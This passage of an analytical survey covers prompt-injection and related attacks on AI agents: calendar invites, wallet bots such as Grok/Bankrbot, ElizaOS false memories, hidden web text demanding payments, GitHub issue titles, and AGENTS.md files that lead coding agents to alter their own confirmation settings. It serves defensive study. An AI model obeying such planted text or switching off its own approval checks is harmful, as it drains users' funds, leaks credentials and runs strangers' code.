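When Zenity published the attack in March, it described the problem as fixed. A later Zenity page, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports a second way around the block, again through a differently written address. Zenity disclosed it to Perplexity but doesn't report a fix, so the original route is closed but the whole problem can't be called solved. Perplexity was right to enforce the limit in code, because that didn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but the code still had to recognise every form of a forbidden address.

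The remedy for the vault attack is less complete. Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, required confirmation for more actions and let companies bar the agent from chosen websites. 1Password added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Zenity Labs say the two settings together would have stopped the attack, but users must turn them on. 1Password regards the problem as a risk created by AI browsers, not a vulnerability in its own product. This makes sense, because Comet used the vault exactly as its owner could have.

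Zenity has since extended PleaseFix to Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge. Some of those attacks began with an email or a link under a social-media post, which supports Zenity's argument that the calendar was only a convenient starting point.

### The LayerX report on Claude Desktop Extensions

Gemini and Comet came with most of the tools that the attackers misused, but in the case that LayerX, a browser security company, published on 9 February 2026, the user had assembled the tools.

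Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for using its Claude models on a personal computer. Its extensions are packaged MCP servers that users can install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. Unlike browser extensions, they run without a sandbox and have the full permissions of the user's account, so they could read any of the user's files or run programs.

LayerX tested Claude with a connector to Google Calendar and with Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "then take care of it for me". One event contained plainly worded instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. Claude read the event and used Desktop Commander to carry out both steps. LayerX says it used no hidden text or special technique to manipulate the model, and that no confirmation prompt appeared.

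LayerX describes this as a transfer of data from a low-risk connector to a high-risk one. Each extension worked as its maker intended, and the two shared only the model's context. The defect, if it is one, was that the model could call a tool able to run any program just after reading a stranger's text.

The test demonstrated that this combination could run an outsider's code on the user's computer. LayerX's claims about scale are weaker. It says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but doesn't explain how it got either figure, and it names only one extension that ran the code. Another extension might have full access to the computer but offer the model only a narrow tool, such as a weather lookup, which a calendar event could not use to install a program. LayerX doesn't give the number that matters, which is how many people had a source of outside text, a tool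 that could run commands and permission for that tool to run without asking.

The severity score also came from LayerX, whose report gives the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating software flaws. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that he had assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard. The flaw deserves a high score because a program run this way could do anything the user could. But version 3.0 reserves a 10 for flaws that need no action by anyone except the attacker, and this test began with a request from the user.

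Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because Claude Desktop's MCP integration is a local development tool and users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson added that the target would have had to install these tools intentionally and allow them to run without prompts. The company recommended treating them with the same caution as other third-party software.

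LayerX attributes the missing confirmation to the product's design, while Anthropic attributes it to the user's choice. If Anthropic is right, a user who had left the prompts on would have had a chance to stop the command. LayerX wants calendar data never to reach a tool with such powers unless the user has knowingly agreed to it at least once. Permission to run Desktop Commander without prompts doesn't meet that requirement, since a user might give it while thinking only of their own instructions.

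The comparison with third-party software has a similar weakness. Someone who installs a program has to decide whether to trust its maker. But here the user could have been right to trust the makers of both extensions and still have run code from a stranger who had made neither. Anthropic's advice to be careful when installing is reasonable but doesn't cover this case.

LayerX also overstates its case when it says no legitimate task would need calendar data to pass automatically to such a tool. A developer could schedule a weekly build in her own calendar and want an assistant to run it. Her event differs from the attacker's in who wrote it, and neither extension needs that information to do its job. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies should agree on a "shared responsibility" model that specifies who secures each part of such a system. As of February 2026, Anthropic had not changed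 the behaviour, and LayerX advised against using MCP connectors on any computer where security matters.

### What the user contributed

The four disclosures differ in what the user had to ask for and what else had to be in place.

| Case | What the user asked | What else the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 2025 | A question about events, usually followed by a reply such as thanks | Linked smart-home devices, or an Android phone for attacks through apps |
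| Gemini, 2026 | A question about the schedule | A calendar whose new events the attacker could see |
| Comet | To accept a meeting | Access to local files, or an unlocked 1Password extension |
| Claude Desktop | To check events and "take care of it" | An extension that could run commands without prompts |

An attack can succeed without a vague request. Both attacks on Gemini worked after the user asked a specific question that called for no action, but they used text written to steer the model away from that question. LayerX's event contained only a list of tasks, and the user's request gave Claude a reason to do them. Tests by Ma, Li and colleagues also suggest that the wording of the request matters, since attacks succeeded more often when the request let outside content determine the action. LayerX reports no comparison with a narrower request, such as "tell me my latest events", so its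 test can't show how much of the result was due to the wording.

Blaming the user for that wording would be harsh. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood it as a request to sort out the schedule, and most people would agree. Claude read the request literally, which was not absurd given that the event described a task.

The choice of extensions mattered more. With only a calendar connector, the worst result would probably have been a disrupted or leaked schedule. But users seldom consider how their tools might combine. Someone might install a calendar connector in January and, for an unrelated reason, a tool for running commands in June. The risk would arise only after the second installation.

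### Does "zero-click" fit?

Zenity and LayerX both call their attacks "zero-click". Here the term means that the victim opens or clicks nothing the attacker sent, though they may give the agent an ordinary request. The LayerX test and both attacks on Gemini fit that definition. The Comet case is less clear, because the victim asked the agent to accept the attacker's invitation. The victim clicked nothing, but did decide to respond to that particular message, much as someone might decide to open an attachment.

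Both companies claim more than the term covers. Zenity says that its file attack needs no "prompts or user interaction", but in the same paragraph describes it as starting when the user asks for a routine task. LayerX makes a similar claim about a test that began with a typed request. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, which sound more alarming if they need no user involvement.

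Nassi and colleagues chose a more careful label, "1/2-click". They reasoned that victims have to ask about their meetings or emails, which might make the attack "1-click", but that people do this several times a day, which makes it nearly "0-click". The label describes the danger accurately, because someone who only asks what is on their calendar tomorrow makes no mistake that training could correct, such as opening a suspicious link.

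They reserved "0-click" for systems that run a model as soon as data arrives, such as Apple Intelligence, which summarises incoming notifications automatically. An attack on such a system would not need the user to ask a question. They did not demonstrate such an attack, but an assistant that sorts new invitations overnight would remove the last step the user still performs in all four of these cases.

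## Wallet access: text that moves money

A victim can change a password stolen through a malicious invitation but has to recover money that an agent pays to a stranger, which with cryptocurrency usually requires the stranger's cooperation. The best-documented cases of such payments involve cryptocurrency, where developers have already connected many agents to wallets.

### How an agent comes to hold money

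Users and developers give agents spending power in several ways:

- A user links a card or bank account to a payment service, and the harness asks that service to make a charge.
- A trader gives a bot an API key, a secret code that lets software place orders on the trader's exchange account.
- A developer connects the agent to a cryptocurrency wallet, which is software that holds a secret key and uses it to authorise transfers.

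As with Ruth's calendar token, the model normally doesn't see these secrets, but a thief who can get the model to request the transfer doesn't need them.

The amount at risk depends on where the money is. With Apple Wallet, the funds stay in a bank account or on a credit line. Fortune's *Crypto wallets keep getting robbed due to a basic design flaw* (2026) contrasts this with popular cryptocurrency wallets such as MetaMask, where the program that makes payments also controls the owner's whole balance. One bad tool call can empty such a wallet unless a spending cap outside the model prevents it. Owners can limit the loss by giving the agent a separate wallet with a small sum in it.

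### What a signature proves

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. On Ethereum and similar networks, an ordinary account has a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key, from which software derives the account's address. To make a payment, the wallet writes a transaction that names the recipient's address and the amount. It then computes a signature from the private key and the exact contents of the transaction. Anyone can check the result:

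- Sign(private key, transaction) = signature
- Verify(public key, transaction, signature) = true or false

Changing a single digit of the amount makes the signature invalid, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the private key. The wallet broadcasts the signed transaction, and the network's computers check it and add it to the ledger.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the key on this transaction, but not why. If a stranger's text leads an agent to call its wallet tool, the payment still carries a valid signature. A blockchain therefore has the same limitation as Ruth's calendar service.

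A bank can correct its own ledger, and a cardholder can dispute a charge. On a public blockchain, no single company can delete a transaction that the network has accepted, and only someone with the recipient's key can send the money back. Some token issuers can freeze their tokens, however, and in 2016 Ethereum's users adopted a rule change to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Most victims can't expect such help. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* lists the other parties' cooperation, public pressure and law enforcement as the remaining options after a transfer.

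### Grok and Bankrbot

On 4 May 2026, a service called Bankr sent a stranger 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. DRB, short for DebtReliefBot, is a cryptocurrency on the Base blockchain. Bankr carries out requests written in ordinary English, which people can make by tagging its account, Bankrbot, on the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok has an X account that replies to users' posts.

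BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's statement that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. But Grok writes its posts in response to strangers, so anyone who could get it to publish a particular sentence had some control over the account and, through it, the wallet.

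Journalists reconstructed the theft from public posts and the blockchain's records. The attacker's message has disappeared from X, and CryptoSlate could not examine it directly. The reported sequence is as follows:

1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership token, which activated Bankr's full transfer features for that wallet.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok that contained Morse code.
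3. Grok translated the code in a public reply. The translation was a request to send the tokens, and the reply tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot accepted the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

CryptoSlate says only that the attacker identified a membership token in the wallet beforehand, while BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describe the token as a gift from the attacker. If so, a stranger expanded what the wallet could do just by sending it a token, without needing anyone on the receiving side to agree.

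Bankr calls the incident a prompt injection that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. That is fair, but the person who wrote to Grok was its user at that moment, and translating a puzzle is a normal task for a chatbot. The reply would have been harmless if only people had read it. Bankrbot, the confused deputy here, made the more serious error of taking the name on a post as proof of who wanted the payment, although the words came from someone else. CryptoSlate likewise treats the incident mainly as a failure of control over the wallet.

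An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, so that one model's output could not steer another, but the developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed owners to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. The block covers only Grok, so any other chatbot that repeats text on request could cause the same problem. The switch works only if an owner turns it on, and Grok's wallet apparently had nobody who would do so.

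The wallet company MetaMask described the theft as the first documented case of a prompt injection draining a live wallet, according to Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026). Accounts differ on how much was stolen and what happened afterwards.

| Source | Value of the 3 billion DRB | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
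| BeInCrypto | Roughly $150,000 in one place, near $174,000 in another | Bankr says 80% came back, and a community group disputes its account |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 | Bankr's developer says 80% came back, with the rest under discussion |
| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 | The holder later returned or converted linked funds |
| Crowdfund Insider, reporting MetaMask's figures | Roughly $204,000 | The funds came back |

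The lowest value implies a price of $0.00005 per token and the highest implies $0.000068. The sources may have valued the tokens at different times, since a small change in the price of such a cheap token makes a large difference to the total. None of these figures shows how much the attacker received from selling the tokens.

QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a security auditor's newsletter, lists a $170,000 loss at Bankr that month among thefts through compromised private keys. If this is the same incident, the label is misleading, because the other accounts describe no stolen key and CryptoSlate says the attacker never touched one.

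The evidence fits theft better than Crowdfund Insider's suggestion that the attacker may have wanted to prove a point rather than keep the money. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and that his X profile vanished within minutes. The DRB Task Force, which speaks for some of the token's holders, says he offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. CryptoSlate mentions reports that he kept some of the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw, which the task force rejects. If the task force is right, the holders recovered most of the money because they had identified the thief, and they might have recovered nothing from a more careful one.

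### Freysa, AIXBT and tampering in transit

MetaMask's claim to a "first" depends on what counts as prompt injection and what counts as theft. In November 2024, an agent called Freysa gave away $47,000, but as part of a game. Players paid to send messages to Freysa, which controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to release it. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before. The organisers put 70% of the fees into the prize.

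After 482 messages from 195 players, one player persuaded the model that its tool for paying out the prize was for accepting donations, and then offered a donation. The model called the tool, and the player won $47,316. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison described the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. He is usually sceptical of such contests when the organisers hide the prompt, but here anyone could inspect the prompt and the source code.

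This was direct prompt injection, and the organisers had invited it. The transfer broke the agent's instructions but not the rules of the game, so it was hardly unauthorised. Only one message succeeded, about 0.2% of the total, but it took the whole prize. That rate would look like excellent resistance in a benchmark, yet it gives little protection to an agent that controls a large balance if attackers can keep trying.

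AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency), about $106,200, in March 2025. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an intruder got into the agent's control panel and queued two prompts that told it to transfer money. The agent had not read any malicious outside content. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) attributes the loss to "malicious prompting" in its summary, but quotes the maintainer's statement that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation".

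The maintainer had a product to defend, but the statement is reasonable if that account of the break-in is accurate. The prompts arrived through the channel the operators used for their own instructions, so the agent had no reason to treat them differently. These tool calls were unauthorised but did not involve indirect prompt injection. A model that ignored every command in web pages and emails would have made the same transfers. Better security for the control panel could have prevented them.

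An attacker could also interfere between the harness and the model. Some developers reach models through a relay, a service that forwards their prompts and returns the model's replies. A dishonest relay could wait for a payment call and replace the recipient's address before the call reached the harness. This is tampering, not prompt injection. The model would have chosen the right payee, so further training would not help, and the harness could detect the change only by checking the reply or the payment independently. The relay could instead add false instructions to the prompt for the model to follow, but it would have little need to, because it could already alter the replies.

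### False memories in ElizaOS agents

Many agents save conversations and reread them later. If an attacker can add text to that record, the agent may treat it as part of its own past. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, ElizaOS bots managed more than $25 million in total.

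The researchers began with a simple attack. They connected an agent to an X account and a wallet, and asked it to post and respond to replies. When one reply asked the agent to send 0.001 ETH to another account, it did. The attack worked first on a test network, where the currency has no value, and then on the main Ethereum network, where the agent sent about $2 of real money from the experiment's own wallet. The agent carried out this stranger's payment request on X more than a year before the Grok theft.

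ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, but this did not prevent the attack. The researchers then added a common defence, marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. This stopped the simple attack but failed when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, because the agent's memory contained that transfer and the malicious request resembled it.

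The paper represents the agent's context as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's prompt, d is outside data, k is fixed knowledge and h is the history of past interactions. *Memory injection* changes h rather than d, the target of ordinary indirect injection, so a defence that marks only d as untrusted will miss it.

ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and applications. In one demonstration on a test network, an attacker messaged the agent on Discord with a fabricated record of past exchanges, surrounded by ordinary questions. The agent answered the last question, which was about flowers, and saved the whole message to that history. Later, a different user on X asked the agent to transfer some currency, and the agent sent it to the attacker's address. This user's request was clear and legitimate, and they had never seen the Discord conversation.

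The researchers also wrote a false instruction directly into another agent's database, and that agent then redirected a transfer. An attacker would need access to the database, so this attack resembles the AIXBT break-in more than the Discord attack. This difference affects how the study's success rates should be interpreted.

The team measured those rates with CrAIBench, a set of more than 150 simulated cryptocurrency tasks and over 500 attack cases. They tested four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model tested. In some runs, the system prompt told the model to ask the user before any financial transaction, but false memories often got past that instruction, which was only more text for the model to weigh.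 A confirmation step in the harness would not depend on the model's judgement.

The 55.1% rate overstates what a stranger could achieve. The benchmark automatically placed the false memory in the prompt and introduced it as a summary of the agent's own past plans. The rate therefore applies only once an attacker has corrupted the memory, and doesn't measure how often an attacker can do that. All four models are also old, and the rates for current ones could be quite different. The finding more likely to last is that an agent needs to record who wrote each item in its memory, because a model that reads the item later may have no other way to identify the author.

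Training helped in a smaller test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on 2,199 cryptocurrency requests extended with false memories and 3,000 harmless tasks. On 121 attacks against single-step tasks, the success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model became slightly better at the tasks. However, the training examples were broadly similar to the test attacks, and nobody revised the attacks to beat the new model. Two attacks still succeeded, and neither payment could have been reversed on a blockchain.

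Patlan and colleagues prefer this approach to lists of approved recipients, which are inconvenient for anyone who often pays new addresses, and to manual confirmation, which they call a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. CryptoSlate takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that code outside the model should decide whether each payment may go ahead. CryptoSlate has the better argument for wallets that hold a lot of money, because their owners can tolerate some inconvenience more easily than an occasional total loss.

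An attacker may be able to make a trading agent lose money without planting a false memory or an instruction. The researchers point out that some agents trade on what people write on social media, so an attacker could create many accounts to praise a token, wait for agents to buy it and then sell at the higher price, though they did not test this. The attack is similar to the false account number on Ruth's invoice, but a list of approved recipients would not help because the money goes to an ordinary exchange.

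### Web pages that ask agents to pay

The ElizaOS researchers attacked their own agents, but by early July 2026 the security company Zscaler had found websites built to take money from other people's agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. Its makers had filled it with search terms so that it would appear when a developer or a developer's agent looked for help with an error. Text hidden from human visitors instructed agents to fix the error by buying a licence key for $3. The site accepted payment by card or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ETH), and anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake key. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each leading to a similar site.

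The same page also asked human visitors to pay for the key, which is ordinary fraud. The hidden text extended that fraud to AI agents. A user who asks an agent to fix a programming error might well approve $3 for a genuine licence. The payment for this key is still unauthorised, because she would refuse it if she knew the key was worthless.

In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, said the small sums may be deliberate. A charge of $1 to $5 is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert and fits within the spending limits that users typically set for agents. A per-payment limit would therefore do little against this scheme, but a limit on total spending would still cap the loss.

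Zscaler tested the site on its own agent, which could browse the web and make payments in a closed environment with no real money. The agent's instructions were to help developers and choose its own tools. Zscaler ran it with 26 models, and four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not say how often it ran each model, so the results don't give a success rate. The agent had no spending limit, but that probably mattered little for a $3 purchase.

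A separate website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It didn't ask for payment, but its hidden text instructed models to recommend it as the official site, which could lead an agent to send its user there. When Zscaler also showed them the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Comparing the account number on an invoice with last month's would help in the same way as having the real site.

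Zscaler's tests show only that some models would pay, though the company says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The Ethereum address on the Python site had received money, but only in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the owner may have used it in earlier schemes. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, says that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, but an AI system wrote that summary and nothing in Zscaler's account supports the claim. Criminals have certainly tried to make agents pay in this way, but Zscaler found no payment that it could trace to an agent.

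## Shell access: project files that lead to commands

The fake documentation site that Zscaler described targeted agents looking for help with a programming error. Such agents can usually do far more than buy a licence key, because they need shell access for their work.

A shell is a program that accepts typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. A command might list the files in a folder, start a program or download a file. Like a programmer, a coding agent needs these commands to run the program and its tests, because it can't otherwise find out whether a change works. When a test fails, it has to read the error, edit the code and try again.

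The shell is a single tool in the harness, but for an attacker it amounts to a whole set of tools.

| What a command can reach | Ordinary use | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Edit source code | Read private documents or delete work |
| Stored passwords and keys | Sign in to the service that holds the code | Copy them and sign in from elsewhere |
| The network | Download a software library | Send files out, or fetch a program and run it |
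| Software publishing | Release a new version | Release an altered version to everyone who uses the software |

Developers' computers hold many such secrets. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) describes how malware called ChainDrop searched for them in August 2026. It looked for publishing tokens and cloud keys, and for secrets in shell settings, the computer's memory and environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to programs. A coding agent's commands could read most of the same places unless a sandbox prevented it, so a user who permits "the shell tool" has agreed to something very vague.

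### How project text reaches the agent

Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom, a programmer, downloads a stranger's project and asks a coding agent to get it running. The agent will probably start with the README, an introductory document that usually lists the setup commands. It may then read code comments, configuration files, error messages, and issues, the problem reports that users post on a site such as GitHub. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue and choose its title.

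As with the requests in Ruth's calendar, most of the instructions in this text are legitimate, and Tom needs the agent to follow them.

Some files exist only to instruct agents. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and other coding agents share a format called AGENTS.md. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has used AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md. An agent loads the file when it starts work in a folder and treats the contents as instructions. Skill files, which users install to teach an agent a particular kind of task, work similarly. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, counts skills, plugins and project files among the untrusted content that agents load with the developer's privileges. Training a model to ignore instructions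 in such files would defeat their purpose, so their safety depends on who wrote them.

The dangerous text can be outside the project. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, in which the project contained no malicious code. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, the researchers put the attack in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory. Claude Code ran it while trying to fix an error, and opened a connection through which an outsider could issue commands. A scan of Tom's download would not have found an attack like this, and the agent could have triggered it by fixing errors, as Tom wanted.

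### When the model runs the command

Tom might notice a strange command on his screen, but many projects run agents with nobody watching. GitHub Actions is a service that runs a project's jobs automatically when something happens, such as a stranger opening an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Some projects use agents in these jobs to sort issues and review changes. The jobs often hold credentials so that they can post comments, call a model or publish software.

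In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported on an attack called Comment and Control, which worked against three such agents. One of them, Claude Code Security Review, checks proposed changes for security flaws. Instructions in a pull request's title could make it run commands, collect credentials and reveal them as a "finding" in its review or in the job's log. As in Miggo's calendar attack, the service that carried the instructions also carried the stolen data. Google's Gemini CLI Action revealed a full API key after reading an issue and its comments. For GitHub's Copilot Agent, a researcher named Guan put instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub does not display to people. Copilot followed them after a developer assigned it the issue.

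According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, raised its severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. It added advice to its documentation but didn't publish an advisory or assign a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many companies find outdated software by comparing what they run with that catalogue, so a change to the documentation wouldn't have alerted them. Anthropic may have seen the matter as one of configuration, since each project decides whose text can start the agent. GitHub initially dismissed the Copilot report as a "known issue".

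Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that in August the security company Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A single issue opened by a stranger was enough to compromise an automated development job.

### When the model edits a setting

On a developer's own computer, the harness often requires approval before it runs a command, but some agents have been able to turn that requirement off.

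In 2025, text planted in a source file, a web page or an issue could lead GitHub Copilot to run any command as the user. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, explains that Copilot could write to files in the project folder without approval, including a settings file for the editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). An experimental setting in that file removed every confirmation, and the planted text could lead Copilot to change it before running commands. One of the researcher's demonstrations harmlessly opened a calculator, and another connected the computer to a remote control server.

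He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was already tracking it and released a fix in August. The US cybersecurity agency assessed the flaw that month. It knew of no real attacks but rated the technical impact "total", according to the official record for CVE-2025-53773, which MITRE publishes.

The researcher found other files that Copilot could misuse. One listed tasks for the editor to run, another could add a malicious connector, and a project folder might contain a different agent's settings. The writer of a November 2025 social-media post, captured by the vulnerability tracker Intruder, reported having bypassed the August fix and said that Microsoft had released another, under CVE-2025-64660.

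Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar flaw. Its agent needed approval to edit certain sensitive files but not to create them, according to *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. If a project had no connector settings file yet, planted text could lead the agent to write one. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how Cursor then started the new connector automatically. A connector is a program, so writing the file had the same effect as running a command.

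SC Media quotes Abu's team at Aim Labs as saying that a proposed edit was already on disk when the user saw it, and that the command ran even if the user rejected the edit. The team reported the flaw on 7 July 2025. Abu gives the fixed version as 1.3 and NVD gives it as 1.3.9, so 1.3.9 is the safer one to rely on. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor says the danger arises "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". The update restricted what the agent could write but did not stop outside text from influencing what it tried to write.

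These were researchers' demonstrations, but in October 2026 a file of this kind turned up on a company's computer. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an AGENTS.md file, written to look like ordinary engineering notes, in a customer's Downloads folder. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the file contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, add a connector chosen by the attacker and install a malicious package. Forever's monitoring software blocked the package before it was installed.

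The company then tested the attacker's file on an isolated machine, where Codex usually ran the program the file specified. The researchers also wrote a version for Claude Code. In about half of their tests, Claude Code changed its settings and connected through their server, which exposed the user's login token.

Nobody knows how the original file reached the folder. Forever showed that a web page can save a file there without asking, and according to the post's title attackers are doing this, but the company didn't establish that it happened to this customer. Its exposure figures are also unclear. The post says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured have employees who run these assistants at all.

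### When a package reaches other users

Programmers usually download packages of other people's code from public collections, such as npm for JavaScript, and each package may require many others. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code on a great many computers.

In December 2025, the makers of Cline, a coding agent available through npm, added an automatic GitHub job in which Claude sorted new issues. They gave Claude a shell and allowed any GitHub user to start the job by opening an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that an issue's title could lead Claude to run an attacker's code.

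The sorting job could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. However, it shared temporary storage with another job, which released new versions every night and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could tamper with files that the release job would later use, a risk that reviewing the sorting job's permissions alone would not have revealed.

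The events took almost two months:

- On 21 December 2025, Cline added the sorting job.
- On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately. Cline did not act on the report.
- On 27 January, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), someone stole the publishing credentials.
- On 9 February, Khan published his findings. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
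- On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that the attacker exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be quite right, because the vulnerable job no longer existed by then. The prompt injection must have happened earlier, and by 17 February the attacker had only an ordinary stolen credential.

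The altered package installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers and was otherwise identical to the previous release. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but fewer people may have been affected because automated systems also download packages. Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that no user received malicious code. But few people would want an agent they hadn't chosen running with full access to their computer, and the attacker could just as easily have installed something worse. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* finds the evidence consistent with a research demonstration, though the users had not agreed to take part in one.

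Cline has since removed the AI sorting jobs and says that any future automation will have no shell. It says that giving such a job a shell is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It also stopped jobs with publishing credentials from using the shared storage, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a particular build.

An attacker can also poison a package without involving a model. On 29 October 2026, someone uploaded a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension to Cursor's marketplace. Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that the copy gathered information about the computer and tried to open a tunnel for remote access. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, some perhaps through Cursor's automatic updates. It appeared under Anthropic's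 verified account, though an Anthropic employee said the company had neither built nor published it. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, so a model's resistance to injected instructions would not have stopped it.

Several worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one project to another, made similar use of coding tools that year. ChainDrop infected 444 npm packages and could start as soon as a developer opened a project in VS Code. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes the Miasma worm, which used seven kinds of configuration file, including those for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, to start the same malicious program. In October, according to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), another worm took over 42 GitHub projects belonging to 11 owners and started through the same three agents or VS Code. In these cases the attackers treated an agent's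 harness as one more program that acts on a configuration file, so the model didn't have to read anything.

### Which parts a patch closed

The clearest example of an ordinary bug came from Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. A project's Git settings can name a helper command that Git runs when it checks which files have changed, and coding agents run this check when they start. If Tom received a project as a zip file and opened it with an agent, a command that a stranger had put in those settings could run on his computer.

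On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws of this kind in seven agents. According to Heaton's *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (2026), the command ran outside the agent's sandbox and without approval. In Claude Code, it ran before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Manifold says the vulnerability is "not in the model, or in anything new", and earlier cases support this. VS Code's developers closed the same kind of hole in 2021, according to paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026). Another company found it in Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic fixed it, but the flaw returned in June, and a second route to it was still open on 1 September. Four of the eight flaws were unpatched at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

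AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, an equally conventional vulnerability, the same month. Plugin marketplaces can "pin" a plugin to a reviewed version. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it, so the owner of a plugin's repository could substitute malicious code (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The Git and plugin flaws fit that claim, because an agent would have been just as exposed to them even if its model never followed instructions from untrusted sources. Fixing how an agent runs Git also does not protect it against a malicious README. Most of the other cases combined the two kinds of weakness.

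| Case | What the repair closed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
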